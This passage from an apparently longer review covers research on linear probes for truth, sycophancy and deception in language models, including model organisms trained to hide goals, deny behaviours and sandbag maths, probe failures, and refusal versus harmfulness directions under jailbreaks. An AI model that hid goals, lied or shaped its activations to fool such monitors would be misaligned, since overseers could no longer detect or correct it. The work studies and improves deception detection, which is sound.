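| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

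Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the first four sets, with about 600 true and 600 false statements in each. It made the false ones by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. This variety makes it harder for a probe to rely on a single word. Each statement appeared as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact." The ethical examples came from an existing dataset of 4,000 short descriptions of actions, to which the assistant replied "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong."

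For the sycophancy set, the model wrote its own answers. Ying and colleagues asked it multiple-choice science and mathematics questions and recorded its choices. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who favoured one option. If the model had chosen A but switched to D when the professor favoured D, they counted the new answer as a lie. The matching honest example had the same biography and question, but the professor favoured A and the model answered A. Because the model agrees with the user in both examples, a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

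The switches may not all have been lies. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, switched its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and did so more often when it had been less confident. When it deferred to a professor on a hard question, it may sometimes have changed its estimate of the right answer. Ying and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping only cases where the model had given its first answer a probability above 0.5. They got similar results when they kept only cases where that answer was correct.

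In the expectation-inverted set, Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user expects falsehoods, so true statements are labelled as lies and false statements as honest. Many people would not call a true statement a lie in this setting, but the reversed labels help distinguish a probe that detects literal truth from one that detects whether the model is doing what the user expects.

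They also used three earlier tests of deception, in which models hide insider trading, deliberately underperform (sandbagging) or lie while playing a role. That made ten datasets in all.

### Transfer on Llama-3.3-70B

The probes were logistic regressions on activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the assistant's reply. Every probe did almost perfectly on new examples from its own dataset. Results on other datasets varied widely:

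| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five types | About 0.28 |
| All ten datasets | Each dataset | Close to the best single probe |

The transfer among the five types is good evidence for a shared signal. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts that were not in its training data, and facts about Frodo are not even about the real world. Probes trained on the five types also transferred to some of the three deception tests, though less evenly.

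Reversed labels taught the expectation-inverted probe to give true statements high "lie" scores. It still did this on ordinary statements, ranking the true one as more deceptive in 72% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.28), so it had partly learned literal truth. A probe that had learned honesty in some broader sense would have scored well above 0.5.

Format may explain some of the failure on sycophancy. In the five types, the assistant's reply contains a whole claim, but a sycophantic reply may be only "I believe the best answer is (D)". The lie and the honest answer then differ only in the option letter, which the probe averages with the words they share.

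### A better measure of similarity between probes

Azizian and colleagues attributed poor transfer to the angles between probes. They measured these with ordinary cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher values tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

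Ordinary cosine gives every coordinate equal weight, even one that hardly varies in the data. Ying and colleagues report that their activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary appreciably along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes could agree along all of those and still look nearly perpendicular because of noise in the rest. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting directions by how much the test data vary along them:

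$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probe directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations.

Take two coordinates with variances of 100 and 1 and no correlation, so that $\Sigma = \text{diag}(100, 1)$, and let the probes be $w_A = (1, 3)$ and $w_B = (1, -3)$. Their ordinary cosine is

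$$\frac{1 - 9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = -0.80$$

which suggests nearly opposite probes. The Mahalanobis version is

$$\frac{100 - 9}{\sqrt{109}\,\sqrt{109}} = 0.83$$

The second figure better describes how the probes behave. An activation at (10, 1) scores 13 on the first probe and 7 on the second, while one at (−10, 1) scores −7 and −13. The first coordinate usually determines the result, and both probes give it the same weight.

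Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2$ = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. This weakens the argument that probes capture separate concepts because they are perpendicular. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the directions for general science and for biology had an ordinary cosine below 0.16. Yet choosing biology answers with the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by the model's own probabilities.

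Mahalanobis similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the 98% less surprising. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is almost perfect there, so any probe with closely matching scores must also do well. The similarity therefore comes close to measuring transfer itself, and it can't predict how a probe will do on a new type of lie until someone has labelled examples of that type.

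For training, the ordinary cosine still matters. If a developer rewards $w_A \cdot h$, the most direct way to raise it is to move the activation along $w_A$. A step of (1, 3) raises the first probe's score by 10 and lowers the second's by 8. Training changes weights and may not be able to move activations so freely. Still, two probes that agree on existing answers could give very different results as rewards.

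### Isolating general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues looked for directions at both ends of the spectrum by repeatedly training probes and erasing the directions they found. They call the procedure Stratified INLP, after an earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

1. They trained one probe on all the datasets together and recorded its direction.
2. They erased that direction from every activation, trained a new joint probe on what remained, and repeated the process. Each new direction was perpendicular to the previous ones.
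3. They did the same with groups of related datasets, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, to remove directions that only some datasets share.
4. They trained probes on one dataset at a time, using whatever information was left.

The first joint direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also worked across the datasets. After the erasures, most directions from single datasets remained accurate on their own dataset but fell close to chance on the others.

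Ying and colleagues used a different erasure method, LEACE, to look for directions between these extremes. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from recovering a chosen label. They erased one type of truth, such as definitional truth, and retrained probes on the others. The new probes were still nearly perfect on their own types. They transferred well to some other types and not at all to others, and the pattern depended on which type was erased. A mathematical model fitted to these results attributed most of the shared information to groups of three to six datasets. That conclusion depends partly on the model's assumption that a probe's performance is the sum of contributions from separate shared subspaces.

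The narrowest directions may not all concern truth. Gemini wrote the true and false statements, and if it falsified logical claims in a consistent way, a probe could detect that pattern and produce a direction that looks exactly like one specific to logical truth. Erasing the general directions first makes this more likely, because it removes the best signals and later probes must rely on whatever else predicts the label. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may contain such cues.

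### Steering towards correct answers

Ying and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B along directions that they had found with Stratified INLP, using 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\text{diff} = \log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

with and without a direction added at layer 15. The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In terms of odds, the correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one in the first case and 7% less likely in the second.

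These effects were small, and largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Steering mostly changed the model's confidence and seldom changed its answer. The useful directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

The comparison may be unfair to the general direction, since the test contained only factual questions and many of the specific directions came from factual statements. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Marks and Tegmark got much larger effects by steering a model's verdict on a statement already in its prompt, but that is a different task from producing an answer. Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect that strengthening the general direction would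 make a model's answers more accurate.

### Before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models from which post-training had produced them. Probes trained on the basic types of truth transferred better to sycophancy in the base models:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probes' directions also moved further apart. In two Qwen models, the same change appeared only when the researchers used stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights in the probe. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training separates sycophantic lies from other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Even without that explanation, the drop is a warning to developers, because ordinary post-training, with no probe in the reward, changed how well a truth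 probe generalised.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found much more in common between sycophancy and other falsehoods. Pandey compared prompts in which a user proposes an answer and asks "Am I correct?" with prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false. Across 12 open models, a median of 67% of the attention heads that responded most to errors in one format also did so in the other. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts. Probes trained on the users' errors detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth.

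Pandey attributes the conflict with Ying and colleagues to probes that overfit the details of each task, and recommends differences of means instead. But the probes behind these AUROCs were also logistic regressions. More likely, the two studies measured different things. Pandey read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, and trained the probe to tell whether the user was wrong. Ying and colleagues read activations from the reply itself, after the model had given in. A model might detect a user's mistake the same way it detects any other false statement, but represent its own sycophantic reply differently.

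Pandey's training experiment casts doubt on the proposed link between geometry and behaviour. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two written answers. The favoured answer corrected the user whenever the user was wrong. In Mistral-7B, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2%, while the AUROC for transfer to false statements went from 0.844 to 0.836. In Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy fell from 52% to 28% and transfer from 0.674 to 0.648. Feedback on outputs, an indirect target, reduced sycophancy without bringing the two signals closer together, which suggests that training changed what the models did with an error signal they already had.

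Flattery about matters of taste may need a separate training target. When Pandey's prompts concerned opinions such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", many of the same attention heads were active, but the direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

### One general direction or a sum of narrow ones

Ying and colleagues correctly point out that a general direction may exist even when a probe transfers poorly. For example, probes trained only on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones, even in models where another direction works for both. But a probe that succeeds on every dataset doesn't prove that the model has a general concept.

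Suppose a model represents the truth of factual statements in one coordinate and the honesty of replies to users in another. True and false statements sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and honest and sycophantic replies at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on statements learns the direction (1, 0), gives every reply a score of 0 and has an AUROC of 0.5 on sycophancy. A joint probe can learn (1, 1) and classify everything correctly, even though the two coordinates are unconnected in the model. Azizian and colleagues found that a joint probe did no better than a sum of separate probes, which is consistent with separate directions like these. The result would also fit a single shared direction, since adding copies of one direction gives the same direction, but their probes' failure on left-out tasks favours separate directions.

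The erasure results don't prove that a model has general truth directions. If ten datasets each had their own separate coordinate, the direction (1, 1, …, 1) would classify all ten correctly and so look general. After it was erased, a probe for one dataset would score that dataset's true examples at 0.9 and another dataset's true examples at −0.1, with the signs reversed for false ones. With a little noise, the second signal would be hard to tell from chance. So a model with only narrow directions could also show one "general" direction followed by specific ones. To produce the five general directions that Ying and colleagues found, it would need several narrow directions for each dataset, which is possible because models often store the same information more than once.

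The expectation-inverted set shows how hard it can be to tell the two readings apart. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $e$ be +1 after an ordinary prompt and −1 after the instruction to be dishonest. The joint probe has to give high scores when $\tau e$ is +1. If the activations recorded only $\tau$ and $e$ separately, any linear probe would rank truths above falsehoods in both settings or below them in both, and would get one setting backwards. Since the joint probe did well in both, the activations must also contain something that depends on the combination:

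$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t + e\, c + \tau e\, d$$

The same activations can be described with one general honesty direction, $d$, or with two narrow truth directions, one for each prompt. The second description fits because the part that varies with truth is $\tau(t + d)$ after an ordinary prompt and $\tau(t - d)$ after the dishonest instruction.

The clearest evidence comes from datasets that the probe did not see in training, and these show that the five types of truth share a real signal. The 70% accuracy that Liu and colleagues achieved on left-out tasks also suggests some shared structure, subject to the doubt about machine-written answers. Sycophancy looks more like a separate signal that a joint probe adds to the rest. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

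If a general truth direction exists but is hard to find, developers should train the probe on as many kinds of truth and deception as they can. A reward computed from that probe would then have a fair chance of covering lies that nobody had thought to label. But if the joint probe is only a sum of separate directions for each kind of lie, the reward covers only the kinds in its training data, and adding another kind extends it to that kind alone.

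A sum also makes it easy for training to raise the score without making a reply less sycophantic. In the two-coordinate example, a sycophantic reply at (0, −1) scores −1 on the joint probe. Training could correct the reply, moving it to (0, 1) and raising the score to 1. It could also leave the reply sycophantic and raise the coordinate for factual statements, which gives (2, −1) and the same score. A developer who saw only the joint score could not tell these outcomes apart. Reading each narrow probe separately would reveal the second outcome, but the developer would first need to know which kinds of lie to look for.

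## Whether lie probes read what a model believes

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition, under which a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes is false. The model must hold that belief in the context where it speaks, but it need not intend to deceive anyone. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle is not lying if it believes the date is correct. A lie probe therefore has to detect the model's belief, and in most training data several other things coincide with that belief.

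### Four readings that agree in honest conversations

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" A probe trained to predict "yes" might track the true answer, the answer the model believes, the answer it is about to give, or the answer the context calls for.

| Situation | True | Believed | About to say | Called for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the truth, and knows it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
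| Asked for the truth, but mistaken | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Told to lie, and obeys | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Told to lie, but tells the truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A training set of well-known facts in honest contexts contains only cases like the top row, where all four columns match. The developer therefore gets the same labels, and the same probe, whichever column they had in mind. Adding more examples of this kind doesn't help, and testing on new ones can't show which column the probe tracks, because a probe that tracks any of them gets every example right. Truth and belief differ only when the model is mistaken, and most researchers exclude those cases by testing only facts that the model is known to have right.

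Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that separates the true answer from the one the context calls for. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter that stands for 0 or 1, and the letters change with each prompt, so the letter alone doesn't reveal which value the model gave. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing well until it lied to the rival on every trial tested, then fitted truth probes at the final layer, just before the answer.

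Probes fitted on ally trials alone had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. It looks as if the training had destroyed or inverted the model's representation of the truth. But on ally trials the true answer and the expected answer are the same label, so they produce the same probe. On rival trials they are opposites, which means that

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}$$

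The probe that scored 0.006 for truth scored 0.994 for the expected answer. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them.

Fitting on honest contexts doesn't always produce this reversal. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their probes fitted only on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The model's behaviour doesn't determine whether a probe reverses, either. Jayabahu also instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie, using various wordings. For one wording, a newly fitted probe and a probe carried over from another wording were both perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986.

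The perfect scores have several limits. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only ones. They also needed labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' scores on ally trials, so the results don't directly show that one probe works in both contexts. Because the prompt states the bit, a probe might only be reading the bit copied from the prompt.

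To address the copying problem, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and perfect from layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4, which is evidence against simple copying. But this model was only instructed to lie, and in one run it lied to rivals 55% of the time and gave allies the right answer 73% of the time. Three attempts to use reward training to produce a reliable liar on this version failed.

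The mixed probe was the better truth probe, but steering along its direction changed behaviour less than steering along the ally-only direction. In the reward-trained Gemma model, steering along the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In an instructed model, on rival trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% across different amounts of steering along the mixed direction, and from 16% to 93% along the ally-only direction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detecting deception does not ensure success at controlling it.

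### Training on instructions to deceive

Most lie probes have deceptive contexts in their training data. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known one in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They trained the probe to distinguish between the two instructions. They left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe would have to rely on the intention to deceive rather than on whether the finished statement was true. The probe transferred well to scenarios such as concealing insider trading, with AUROCs of at least 0.96.

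Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each harmless reply, then sets the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and used their 99th percentile as the threshold. Pooling gives a 500-token reply a hundred times the weight of a 5-token one, so the threshold may not flag 1% of replies. Correcting the calibration lowered the true positive rate on role-played lies from 96% to 73.2% but did not affect the AUROC.

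A good probe can look poor even when its threshold is set correctly. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts written by Gemini, so it must have detected something visible in the transcripts, not Gemini's private belief.

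The instruction-pair method has a version of the labelling problem. It labels each example by its instruction, so the training data cannot separate an intention to deceive from the mere presence of an instruction to deceive. Jayabahu applied the method to the secret-bit game, using inserted replies that never mentioned the bit and so were not lies. The probe still told the two instructions apart with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when its test examples resembled its training examples.

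A detector that relies on an instruction to deceive should fail when there isn't one. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector used to supervise training had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on replies that followed an added instruction to deceive, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on deceptive replies without one. Unprompted deception may also be harder to detect for other reasons, for example because the model half-believes its own claim.

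### Confusing truth with compliance

An honest answer usually also follows the rules, because post-training teaches models to be honest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes a compliance test in which honesty and rule-following conflict. The system prompt requires an answer in square brackets, the question is "What is 7+6?", and the probe passes if it rates "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". In the paper's likelihood test, a long series of examples rewards wrong answers, so that the model assigns the false answer a higher probability.

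They also had models answer questions as 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed both the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true one after the character's prompt, so that the two could not be told apart by their prompts. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight earlier probes they tested, followed by their own.

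| Training data | Characters | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, with negations | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, with negations and forced wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

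Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test. The eighth scored 0.956, but it ranked every false answer above the true one in another test, where a character privately held a false belief. A reward computed from most of these probes would teach a model to prefer a well-formatted false answer to a badly formatted true one.

The probe in the last row differs from the one in the first mainly because it also trained on questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?", where the system prompt orders the model to answer "No". The data include both answers, labelled by factual accuracy. These questions were designed to break the link with compliance, so the perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. The result on the characters is better evidence, because none of them appeared in the training data.

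Lie probes probably still confuse truth with other things. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe almost perfectly separated truth from likelihood, characters' beliefs and compliance, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt.

It is also debatable whether the flat-earther's answers are lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count them as lies because they contradict the model's answers as an ordinary assistant, and because the user gets the same misinformation either way. Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, a model that has sincerely adopted its character's belief isn't lying. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play characters from past eras. The direction that separated falsehoods believed in the period from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. A model may therefore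 represent what its character accepts separately from what is true, in which case a probe for one would be a poor guide to the other.

### Whether deception is one category

Probes trained with different instructions might also detect different kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and no other choice accounted for more than 3%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, white lies, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

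| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is heterogeneous, and that developers should choose probes for the particular threats they face. The last row somewhat overstates the benefit of this, because they picked each best probe after seeing the results. The best of 16 noisy scores will beat the average even if all 16 probes are equally good. But the differences between probes are real, because when they chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

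It is less clear whether the probes match the named types of deception. On artificial datasets, each built around one type, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three types expected by chance. Scores had an average correlation of 0.85 among the six probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies. Only the "counterfeit" probe was distinct from all the others. These results look more like a few overlapping signals than 16 kinds of deception, much as with the five types of truth.

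Some of the variety may not concern deception. In one example, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before its crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may flag a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

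This is another example of the compliance problem. The dataset it comes from also showed the largest gain, from 0.374 (below chance) to 0.697. The type-specific probes may do better partly because they rely less on compliance. Repeating the comparison with forced wrong answers in the training data would show how much of their advantage comes from this.

### Models trained to lie

The lies that worry developers most would come from a model whose training had given it a hidden goal. To study such lies, researchers build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of these and found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model that learns to answer "no" to a certain question, for example, may do so by reflex, without believing that the answer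 is "yes". Many of the models were also based on Llama 3.3 70B, which reports its own behaviour unreliably. When asked about four hidden behaviours that it didn't have, it claimed to have them on 17.5–20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms, with seven hidden behaviours between them, from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some treated every user as a woman and others treated every user as a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. Others invented citations on AI safety, promoted themselves over rival models, or deliberately failed maths questions asked in English. For each model organism, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, had another model tidy the responses,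 and trained the model on them without the system prompt.

They verified the hidden beliefs mainly by reading the models' reasoning, and discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested two of the behaviours on new kinds of question. For example, a French translation may need a masculine or feminine ending to match the speaker's gender. Qwen 3.5 acted on the gender it had learned in 60% of such cases, and Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

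Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The instruction-pair probe follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and reads the activation at its yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
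- The judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning.

They first tested the detectors on prompted lies. They took trivia questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure and paired them with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlations between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. On the models trained to lie, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse. The table gives medians, and the prompted lies in it come from the same base models.

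| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set on ordinary harmless conversations. The instruction-pair probe's ranking was still well above chance, but its classifications were barely better than guessing. If the scores in each class followed normal distributions of equal width, the best threshold for an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. A better threshold would therefore have recovered only about half of the drop.

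The judge did best on the models trained to lie, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the design favoured it. The system prompts used to produce the training data told several of the models to think explicitly about the hidden fact, and the filter then removed lies whose reasoning didn't mention it. If a model lies 100 times and its reasoning reveals the belief in 60 cases, the test keeps only those 60. A judge that catches 50 of them has a true positive rate of 83%, even if it would have missed the other 40 lies. On prompted lies, the judge's balanced accuracy was above 0.9 for most models that write out their reasoning, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't.

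This bias is hard to avoid because researchers can only test detectors on lies that some method has already exposed. To show that a model is lying, they have to establish what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection.

### Failures in the probe and failures in the model

If a new probe succeeds on the same activations where an old one failed, the fault was in the old probe. By this reasoning, the reversals in Jayabahu's game came from the probes' training data, and so did at least some of the confusion with compliance. The cause of the failures on models trained to lie is harder to identify, because that training changed the models too.

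For one behaviour, Cooney and colleagues tested whether the probes failed because of the fine-tuning or because of the type of lie. They put the instructions about the user's gender in the system prompt of a Qwen 3.5 27B that had not been fine-tuned, so that it told the same lies. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still at or near chance, so their training data was inadequate for detecting this type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the fine-tuned model.

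However, fine-tuning had not removed the information. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, mostly containing statements that agree with or contradict something said earlier. Their main probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. On the Qwen 3.6 versions of the seven model organisms, its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported for the Did-You-Lie probe across both versions. The comparison is approximate because the studies also used different questions and honest examples.

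Single-layer linear probes trained on the same broad data had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers. Much of the improvement therefore came from the larger probe. A single direction is the simplest thing to reward in training, but it recovers less of the signal.

The model's reasoning was still in context for those scores. When Hollinsworth and colleagues removed it and asked "Did you respond truthfully?", the probe's median score over eight model organisms was 0.91. They got the same figure without a probe by comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies. It could not replace a careful investigation or, on this evidence, a direct question.

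The probe did worst on the model that failed maths questions on purpose, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone simply asks. In its reasoning, the model tended to write that it was trained to underperform, while the other models stated the hidden fact directly. A separate model that answers questions about activations also did worst on this model. When the previous turn showed the model failing a maths question, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93, which could mean that the example made the model aware of its goal. But the example also added evidence against the model's denial, and the probe had been trained on conversations with such evidence, so the improvement doesn't settle whether the low score was due to the probe or the model.

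Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to behave normally with users on the free tier. The model denied having this goal to both groups. The probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997, but it flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials. If the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it talks to free users, the probe was right not to flag those denials. But the same model will still promote Bird Labs to enterprise customers, so rewarding denials that the probe classifies as honest could leave that goal in place.

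## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Probes for harmful requests have a problem similar to that of lie probes, which may detect what a model is about to say instead of what it believes. A well-behaved assistant refuses the harmful requests in a typical dataset and answers the harmless ones, so the labels "harmful" and "about to refuse" coincide, and a probe trained on them could be detecting either. A developer who trains a model on such a probe may want it to judge requests well, but get a model that has only learned to refuse.

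In 2024, interpretability researchers examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction controlled refusal in each. When they added this direction to the activations, the models refused even harmless requests. Other researchers then used the refusal direction as a measure of harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the direction does measure harmfulness.

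Refusal may involve more than one direction. Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how safety training changed the activations of Llama 3 8B in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They found that one dominant direction governed refusal. Smaller directions, which represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, strengthened or weakened it.

### Two tokens with different information

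A chat model receives the user's instruction inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the instruction to mark where the reply should begin. The last token of the instruction and the last token of the template can both draw on the whole request, so in principle they could hold the same information.

Ordinary examples can't show what each token represents, because harm and refusal occur together in them. Suppose an activation had one coordinate for harm and one for refusal. Harmful requests that the model refuses would be at (1, 1), and harmless requests that it answers would be at (0, 0). The difference of means would be (1, 1), which gives the same score to a harmful request that the model answers, at (1, 0), and a harmless request that it refuses, at (0, 1).

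Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests they accepted and harmless requests they refused. They formed one cluster from refused harmful requests and another from accepted harmless ones, and checked which cluster each mistake was closer to. At the last token of the instruction, the mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful cluster. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so those same requests were closer to the harmless cluster.

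The refused harmless requests are especially useful because a signal that reflected only vocabulary would probably have grouped them with the harmful requests. Models often refuse such requests because of an alarming word, such as "kill" in "How do I kill a Python process?"

The two signals also differ in some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In these cases, the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by the harmfulness cluster it falls into. On jailbreaks that try to persuade Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to detect harmful content. Latent Guard can't catch every jailbreak, because some also weaken the harmfulness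 signal.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal while leaving recognition of harm mostly intact. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal representation of those requests as harmful changed very little. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a model, but it tells a developer less about using the harmfulness direction as a training target, because the fine-tuning rewarded certain outputs without rewarding any change in the harmfulness reading itself.

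### Asking the model about harm

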